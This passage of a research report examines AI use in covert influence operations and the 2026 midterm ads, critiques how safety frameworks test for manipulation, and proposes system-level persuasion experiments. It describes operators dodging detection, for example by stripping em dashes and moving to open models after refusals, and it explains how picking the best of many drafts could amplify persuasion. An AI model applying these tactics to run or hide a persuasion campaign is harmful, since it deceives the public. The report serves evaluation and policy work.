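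Much of the activity OpenAI reports is drafting and translation. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, June 2025) describes an operation with likely links to Iran that prompted ChatGPT in Persian for about a dozen tweets at a time in English or Spanish. Accounts posing as residents of the US, the UK, Ireland and Venezuela then posted them. The October 2025 report of the same name describes a more elaborate process that apparently belonged to a Russian marketing company. Its staff had ChatGPT turn long Russian texts into video scripts and translate them into French for African audiences. In some cases they also split a script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each, apparently for use in another company's video model.

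Some operators also let a model make choices. A marketing company in the Philippines had ChatGPT analyse posts about President Marcos and suggest themes for replies, then write large numbers of short comments on each theme. A Chinese network asked a model for the best times to post. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) covers a commercial operation in which, according to The Hacker News (2025), Claude decided when the operation's fake accounts would comment on, like or share other people's posts.

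Only one of these operators is known to have planned anything like message testing. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese company that used ChatGPT to write posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The company also had ChatGPT edit an internal document, which described a plan to grow on Facebook through ordinary posts and paid advertisements, with "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences". OpenAI gives no results from such tests, so the company may never have run them. If it did, it probably measured clicks and shares, not changes of opinion.

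In other operations, AI had only a supporting role. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank that claimed to be in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute. They filled its website largely with copied material. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet.

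### How far the posts travelled

OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, according to how far their material spreads beyond the accounts that post it. The table covers OpenAI's reports of June and October 2025, its two 2026 reports on Russian and Chinese campaigns, and its broader report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The table counts two Chinese campaigns separately, although OpenAI gave them a single shared rating.

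| Rating | What it means | Number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, little or no spread to real audiences | 3 |
| 2 | Several platforms, little or no spread to real audiences | 6 |
| 3 | Several platforms, some spread to real audiences | 3 |
| 4 | Mainstream news outlets carry the material | 2 |
| 5 or 6 | Higher levels of impact | 0 |

Nine of the 14 operations hardly reached anyone beyond their own accounts. Tweets from the operation linked to Iran typically got 150 to 350 views and no likes. The Philippine company wrote several hundred comments for one news post, which drew about 23,000 comments in all. A Chinese police-linked unit, which OpenAI did not rate, recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them, under 0.3%, got over 300 shares or comments.

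The two operations with a rating of 4 did almost as badly on social media. One promoted the cause of an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. The other praised Russia's role in Africa. Both earned their rating because news websites published their articles. Many of the articles about Africa named a Dr Manuel Godsin as their author, and OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. These operators got further by persuading a few editors, or finding sites that accept almost anything, than by posting directly to the public.

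One batch of tweets allows a rough comparison of how much the text and the posting account affect views. An operator linked to the Russian network Rybar generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The views differ by a factor of about 2,600 and the followers by a factor of about 700. If views rise in proportion to followers, everything else, including wording, timing and luck, accounts for a factor of less than four.

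This is a single batch, and views don't measure persuasion. Still, even picking the best of a hundred drafts every time would only roughly double the effect per reader, so an operator with a small account would gain far more from a larger audience.

Engagement figures can also overstate how much real people responded to a campaign. One Chinese network generated 220 comments for a TikTok video attacking a Pakistani activist. The video displayed 199 comments, so the network probably wrote most of them. The commercial operation that Anthropic reported ran more than 100 personas and interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of its content went viral, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Those interactions include comments and likes that the personas gave to real users, who may have ignored them.

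The Breakout Scale measures spread, so a rating of 4 doesn't mean that an operation changed anyone's mind. A low rating is better evidence that an operation persuaded few people, because people can't be persuaded by posts they never see. But these operations are weak evidence of how much selection can add, because an operation that doesn't measure persuasion can only guess which outputs are persuasive. Where OpenAI saw the operators' own records, the operators had counted things like posts, shares and account restrictions.

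### The operations that developers miss

Developers catch some kinds of operations more easily than others. We know when DC Weekly adopted AI partly because its operators accidentally published the model's notes. More careful operators leave fewer traces, and several in OpenAI's reports had begun removing the em dashes that many readers associate with AI text.

Operators can also move to models that the original developer can't monitor. In October 2025, the police-linked Chinese user asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's reports also mentioned the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can run on their own computers. Anthropic has also seen users move to open-source models when its safeguards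 hindered them, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). OpenAI linked the operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before, so a ban by one company hadn't stopped that actor from using another company's model.

Enforcement also keeps the measured reach low. When OpenAI banned the accounts of the network behind the TikTok video, it judged that the network was still at an early stage. By the Chinese user's own count, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within days. Some of these operations might have grown if nobody had intervened.

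Other biases can make operations look more sophisticated or successful than they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its published cases are the most notable and novel, so ordinary misuse is probably less sophisticated. Operators have reasons to exaggerate their success to clients and superiors. OpenAI initially rated the Russian marketing company's operation a 3, partly because British websites seemed to be its partners. It lowered the rating to 2 after other investigators found that the operators had probably exploited security flaws to add their content to those sites.

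A very successful operation would also be hard to hide, whichever model it used, because journalists and platforms look for content that spreads widely. The absence of any operation rated 5 or 6 is therefore some evidence that such successes are rare. It is weaker evidence about operations that persuade a modest audience well, for instance by testing messages privately and running a model on their own machines. The public record probably understates what skilled operators achieve, though nobody can say by how much.

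### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Election campaigns work more openly than covert operations, but their use of AI is also hard to measure. The Wesleyan Media Project, a nonpartisan group that tracks political advertising, estimates that at least $187 million went into AI-made ads in the 2026 US midterms. More than 90% of that money supported Republican candidates, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

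The number of such advertisements grew quickly. Wesleyan Media Project's first count, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, found 33 by May, 20 of which had first run since the beginning of April. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counts 164 by early September, with spending of just under $80 million. Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) reports that by October there were more than 200, and that spending on all campaign advertising had passed $10 billion. Even the final $187 million is therefore less than 2% of all campaign advertising spending.

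These are minimum figures, and the researchers' search methods affected which advertisements they counted. They followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and watched for visuals that looked AI-made. Of the advertisements they had found by May, only 48% carried a disclaimer. They could easily have missed an AI-made scene that looked real, or an advertisement with an AI-written script and human actors. The count mostly covers recognisable AI video, whereas most persuasion experiments have tested AI-written text.

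Strategists who spoke to NPR did not think the advertisements had mattered much. Basil Smikle, a Democrat, said they weren't necessarily pivotal and often became absurd. One showed the Democratic governor of New York strolling through a park and promoting a "political delusion pill". Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican, found none of them memorable but thought they were useful for reinforcing a campaign's themes. A voter in Texas knew he had seen AI advertisements because they looked so fake, but he couldn't remember what was in them.

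These judgements cover only the advertisements that people recognised as AI, and they are about memorability rather than persuasion. A strategist would not notice an effect of a point or two, the average for candidate advertisements in Swayable's tests, and viewers may forget an advertisement that slightly changed their opinion of a candidate.

The election results can't settle the question either, because almost all the money supported Republicans in a year with a strong swing to Democrats. Months before the vote, Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* had described low presidential approval and public concern about prices. Suppose AI advertisements helped each Republican who used them by 1 percentage point, while the national mood hurt every Republican by 5. The candidates with AI advertisements would still have done 4 points worse than usual, and many would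 have lost.

Comparing Republicans who used AI with Republicans who did not would remove the difference between parties, but the two groups may still differ in ways that affect their results. A candidate short of money may turn to cheap AI video, and one already losing may be more willing to try something outrageous. A single race also reveals little about AI's effect. Ken Paxton won the Republican primary for Senate in Texas after an AI advertisement supporting him showed his opponent dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. He then lost the general election, although his campaign and supporters had made several deepfakes of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico.

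The likely effects are also too small to detect in election results. At the $3,000 per vote that Broockman suggests for partisan races, $187 million would win about 62,000 votes, or about 1,250 per race if the money were split evenly among 50 races. If careful testing made the advertisements 32% more effective, as in Hewitt's simulation of a $1 million campaign, it would add about 400 votes per race, far fewer than the usual difference between a forecast and a result.

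Researchers could measure such effects by randomly assigning similar voters to see an AI-made advertisement, a conventional one for the same candidate, or neither. They would also need to know how the campaign chose its advertisements. There is no public record of which campaigns had a model write many drafts, how many drafts they tested, or whether they ran the ones that tested best. Public figures on AI text conversations with voters cover replies and conversations but not votes.

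Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) predicted that the most important uses of AI in the midterms might not become known until 2027 or later. A campaign that found a reliable way to select persuasive messages would have good reason to keep it secret until after the next election. Steinhauser expects consultants to use data from this election to target individuals with AI advertisements in the next one.

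## What safety frameworks infer from model tests, and how a whole system could be tested

Developers and regulators have to decide whether a model is safe before any campaign has used it, so they rely heavily on tests of the model itself. Some have written down what they will conclude from the results.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company handles models that might cause severe harm. It centres on Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model could cause such harm without precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this level if, through its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" on high-stakes matters, resulting in additional harm on a severe scale compared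 with a world without generative AI.

King (2026), in the company's web post *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says the level covers "direct human-AI interactions". That includes a voter who argues with a chatbot, but apparently not one who reads an article the chatbot wrote for somebody else to publish. Many of the influence operations OpenAI has exposed used models to write posts and articles, so on this reading they would fall outside the level, however persuasive they were.

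Under the framework, if a model crosses an "alert threshold" set below the critical level, Google DeepMind analyses the risk further and prepares a response. A model that reaches no critical level "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk", on the grounds that it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to severe harm. This rule treats a test of the model as a limit on the severe harm it can do. Google DeepMind qualifies the rule by calling the manipulation level exploratory, and King notes that laboratory behaviour doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

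Elsewhere in the framework, the company distinguishes between a model and the system around it. It tries to test models with the extra software and computing power that users are likely to add. It also expects any acceleration of AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It makes no similar point about campaigns in the section on manipulation.

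### How the company judged Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies these rules to a study of 610 people in the UK, in which 421 talked with a model told to manipulate them and 189 read one-sided flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both outperformed the flashcards on most measures, and the two models did not differ significantly. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level and that the results were not near the alert threshold, for which it gave no number.

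The lack of a significant difference between the two models is weak evidence that they are equally manipulative. Even if 421 people had talked with each model, the margin of error on the difference between two shares near 50% would be about 7 percentage points.

The same report measures other dangers in a way that already includes selection.

| Danger | Attempts by the model | What counts |
|---|---|---|
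| Cyberattacks | 10 to 200 per challenge | Whether any attempt succeeds |
| Automated AI research | 16 per task | The best score, on most tasks |
| Manipulation | One conversation per participant | The difference between groups of people |

An attacker needs only one method that works, so it makes sense for the company to count a hacking challenge as solved after a single success. If it averaged over attempts, a model that succeeded once in 200 tries would score 0.5%. A campaign can likewise discard failed outputs, but the manipulation test includes them in its average.

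The difference has a practical reason, which doesn't apply to fixed messages. A program can check whether a hacking attempt worked, but nobody can measure the effect of a single conversation.

The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro doesn't extend to newer models. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the safety assessment of that October 2026 model can't rule out that it has reached various thresholds, though manipulation may not be among them. xAI also tests for harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattack capabilities, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

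### Why OpenAI dropped its threshold

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the list. It covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irremediable.

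The company says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria" but does not say which criteria they fail. A manipulated election might do enormous damage without meeting the definition of severe harm, because the deaths or losses would be hard to trace to it. Persuasion also usually works slowly, and people could persuade one another well before 2021.

OpenAI's other reason is that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It now relies on restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigating misuse such as influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

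OpenAI therefore claims no limit on its models' total influence, and its framework no longer requires a persuasion test that could serve as a warning. Usage rules can in principle address selection and scale, which model tests miss, but they work only if OpenAI can detect violations. It can't see what a campaign does with a text after copying it. The police-linked user in China continued the campaign after ChatGPT refused to help plan it.

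### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. One way to meet them is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which covers large-scale risks in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers who sign this chapter must assess four risks for every such model, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of either a large part of the public or a few people who make important decisions. It names persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as methods.

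This definition is broader than Google DeepMind's. It mentions conversations as a particular concern but isn't limited to them, so a campaign that publishes AI-written articles could fall under it. The code also lists a model's reach, its number of users and its capacity for high-volume work as things that can increase risk.

Yet the rule for accepting a risk is narrower than the definition. For manipulation, developers must define risk tiers by model capabilities. Estimates of the overall risk are optional. A developer could therefore consider reach when analysing the danger, then approve the model based on a capability score.

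Other parts of the code make it hard to treat that score as a limit on total effects. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, monitor the model after release, and add a safety margin in case their tests failed to bring out the model's full abilities. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A developer relying on an average effect could reasonably be expected to include message testing. Under the code, a model test is therefore mainly a warning sign and only one of several pieces of evidence.

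The code's wording even allows for testing a whole system. Evaluators must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors", which means getting as much out of the model as people misusing it could. The code's examples are technical, such as extra computing power, tools and further training. But political campaigns already test alternative messages on survey panels, so an evaluator who tests only average outputs arguably isn't matching what campaigns can do.

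### Whether a test of a model can limit harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in the essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that most safety questions can't be answered by looking at a model alone. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link. Its text may be identical to that of an ordinary marketing email. The harm comes from the link and the sender's purpose, and the model has no information about either. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in email filters.

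Their argument applies well to persuasion. The same essay on a ballot measure could be a student's homework or one of a hundred drafts in a well-funded campaign, and no test of the essay can show how many people will read it.

If a model can't write a coherent paragraph even with expert prompting and further training, no amount of selection will make it useful for propaganda. A test that finds such an inability can therefore still show that harm is limited. But this argument hasn't worked for persuasion for years, because GPT-3 already wrote propaganda nearly as persuasive as the human originals.

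Defenders of model tests can reply that the tests overstate the risk enough to offset what they leave out, because participants pay far more attention than a campaign's real audience does. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, required participants to have at least five exchanges with the model.

The test's pessimism depends on how much of the effect survives outside the laboratory. Suppose selection multiplies the effect per exposure by 1.5 and repetition doubles the total. The laboratory figure is then an upper limit on the effect per person only if less than a third of the effect survives. The specialists surveyed for the 2025 framework paper gave a median estimate of 14%, which would make the campaign's effect 42% of the laboratory figure. But their estimates ranged from 1% to 60%, and at 60% the campaign would achieve 1.8 times the laboratory effect.

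The elicitation may also be weaker than it looks. Google DeepMind's test used instructions, while the institute study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training could raise persuasion by up to 51%. OpenAI tries to match the best techniques available to attackers in its tests, but it regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

The defenders are probably right about the effect per person in many campaigns, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right about total harm. Total harm also depends on how many people a campaign reaches, which no test of a model can measure. If the laboratory effect is 2 percentage points and 42% of it carries over to real campaigns, one that reaches 10,000 people persuades 84 of them and one that reaches 10 million persuades 84,000.

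### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, offer a way to combine evidence about models with evidence about their users. Goldstein also led the GPT-3 propaganda experiment, and Sastry worked at OpenAI. They divide the assessment of any malicious use into three stages:

- Plausibility: can the system do the task at all, even once? Testers try to make it do so, usually before release.
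- Performance: how well does it do the task, at what cost, and how much better than existing methods? The evidence comes from benchmarks, experiments on people and estimates of what the system adds for a bad actor.
- Observed use: do people actually use it this way? Developers monitor their products, and journalists and researchers investigate.

Testing plausibility is quick and relatively cheap, but failing to find an ability is evidence that harm is limited only if the testers tried hard enough. A better prompt or a second attempt may reveal what the first test missed, which Goldstein and Sastry call the capability elicitation problem. Performance studies cost more and take longer, and they estimate how useful a system is only under the conditions tested. Their results show the limits of what a campaign can do only if it works under similar conditions. Evidence of use arrives after release,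 when people may already have been harmed, and it may miss skilled operators, who try to stay hidden, so it can establish a minimum level of misuse but not a maximum.

For persuasion, the first question is settled and the third is only partly answered, so better studies would help most at the performance stage. But the framework is designed to assess how likely misuse is, so a system could go through all three stages without anyone learning how many people a campaign would persuade.

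Goldstein and Sastry also suggest a precaution that takes little effort. If a system narrowly fails a test and known techniques could close the gap, evaluators can count the ability as plausible. Evaluators of persuasion could add a similar safety margin for selection without running a new experiment. With a spread between a third and a half of the average effect, perfectly choosing the best of a hundred drafts would give 1.8 to 2.25 times the average. Doubling the measured average for fixed messages would therefore cover most of what selection could add, but not what repetition or reach could add.

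### Designs for testing a system

In biology, developers already run experiments on people working with AI. Panoplia Laboratories, with partial funding from an industry group, randomly assigned novices to do laboratory work with language models or with only the internet. Google DeepMind used the preliminary results because answers to written questions may be weak evidence of what someone can do at a laboratory bench. Similarly, testing a written message may not show much about what a campaign can achieve.

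The table gives rough costs for four experiments on persuasion, assuming that the average message persuades 2 people in 100, with a spread of 1 percentage point, and that opinion is evenly divided. Each participant costs $2.50 per session, the figure Hewitt and colleagues used. Comparisons between groups have an 80% chance of detecting the difference they are designed to detect.

| Design | What the result would limit | Cost of participants |
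|---|---|---|
| Teams working with or without AI | The average gain for teams with similar skill, time and money | $400,000 |
| Measuring the spread across 40 drafts | What a campaign can gain by choosing among a moderate number of similar drafts | $250,000 |
| Forecasting rare drafts, then testing the best | What a much larger search could find, if the forecast holds | $125,000 |
| Ten weekly messages against one | How far effects build up in one person over ten weeks | $490,000 |

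If researchers also asked people's opinions beforehand, and this removed three-quarters of the random variation, each study would cost about a quarter as much. Even without that saving, the largest would need about twice as many participants as the 76,977 in the institute study.

**Teams with and without AI.** Researchers would recruit 64 teams with campaign experience and give half of them a model. All teams would get the same brief, deadline and testing budget, with a bonus for the most persuasive final message. Each team's final message would then be shown to 2,500 new readers, so lucky scores in the teams' own tests couldn't inflate the result. This design would reliably detect a difference of 1 percentage point between the two groups.

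With only five teams on each side, the study would probably miss any difference below about 1.8 points, however many people read the messages. Showing a random draft from each AI team to another 2,500 readers would add $200,000 to the cost, but it would show how much of the gain came from selection and how much from AI drafting. The average over 32 teams still wouldn't be an upper limit on what the most skilled campaign could do.

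An evaluator could estimate what selection adds without using teams, by having the model write 40 messages and showing each one to 2,500 people. After removing sampling error, the evaluator could estimate the spread in the messages' effects as 1 point, give or take about 0.45. If the effects are normally distributed, the best of a hundred drafts would persuade between 3.4 and 5.6 people in 100. That range is wide, but a reader would learn much more about selection from it than from an average of 2.

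Evaluators can learn little about rare, exceptionally persuasive messages from forty drafts. They could also report the effect of the most persuasive message they tested, but only after retesting it on new people.

**Forecasting rare outputs.** Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, then measured how quickly the highest probabilities rose as they added queries. By extending that trend, they could predict risks for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

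A simplified version for persuasion starts with S(e), the share of drafts whose effect is above e. If the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line among the best drafts, then

ln S(e) = a − b · e

The best of N drafts should score near the level that one draft in N exceeds. Setting S(e) to 1/N gives e = (a + ln N)/b. Suppose one draft in ten persuades more than 3.3 people in 100 and one in a hundred persuades more than 5.6. In this formula, each tenfold increase in rarity adds 2.3 points, so one draft in a thousand should exceed 7.9. Under a bell curve with the same mean and spread, one draft in ten would also exceed 3.3, but one in a thousand would exceed only 5.1. The forecast therefore depends on data from the most persuasive drafts.

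Those data are much harder to get for persuasion. Jones and colleagues could estimate their probabilities from the model, without human participants, whereas measuring the effect of a single message takes thousands of readers. An evaluator would have to use a program to score perhaps 10,000 drafts, extrapolate the trend in those scores, and then compare the top 20 with 20 random drafts on real people. With 25,000 readers for each set, the comparison would usually detect the benefit of choosing drafts by score if the scores correlated at about 0.5 with the true effects, but it could easily miss the benefit if the correlation were weaker.

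Counting manipulative language would be a poor way to score the drafts. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds.

To measure the effect of repeated exposure, researchers could randomly assign people to read either one campaign message or ten over ten weekly sessions. Everyone would attend all ten sessions, and the one-message group would read neutral texts in the first nine and the campaign message in the last, so that both groups had just read a campaign message. About 9,800 people per group would be enough to detect whether ten messages have at least twice the effect of one, before allowing for dropouts.

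Comparing one message with two would cost more. If the second message added only a third of the first one's effect, the study would need about 88,000 people per group, which would cost roughly $880,000 at two sessions per person.

None of these experiments measures reach, because researchers pay everyone to read the message. To measure reach, evaluators need records from real campaigns, such as the share of people who open a message, reply to it or keep talking. Firms that run AI text conversations already collect some of these figures, and regulators could ask for them without running an experiment.
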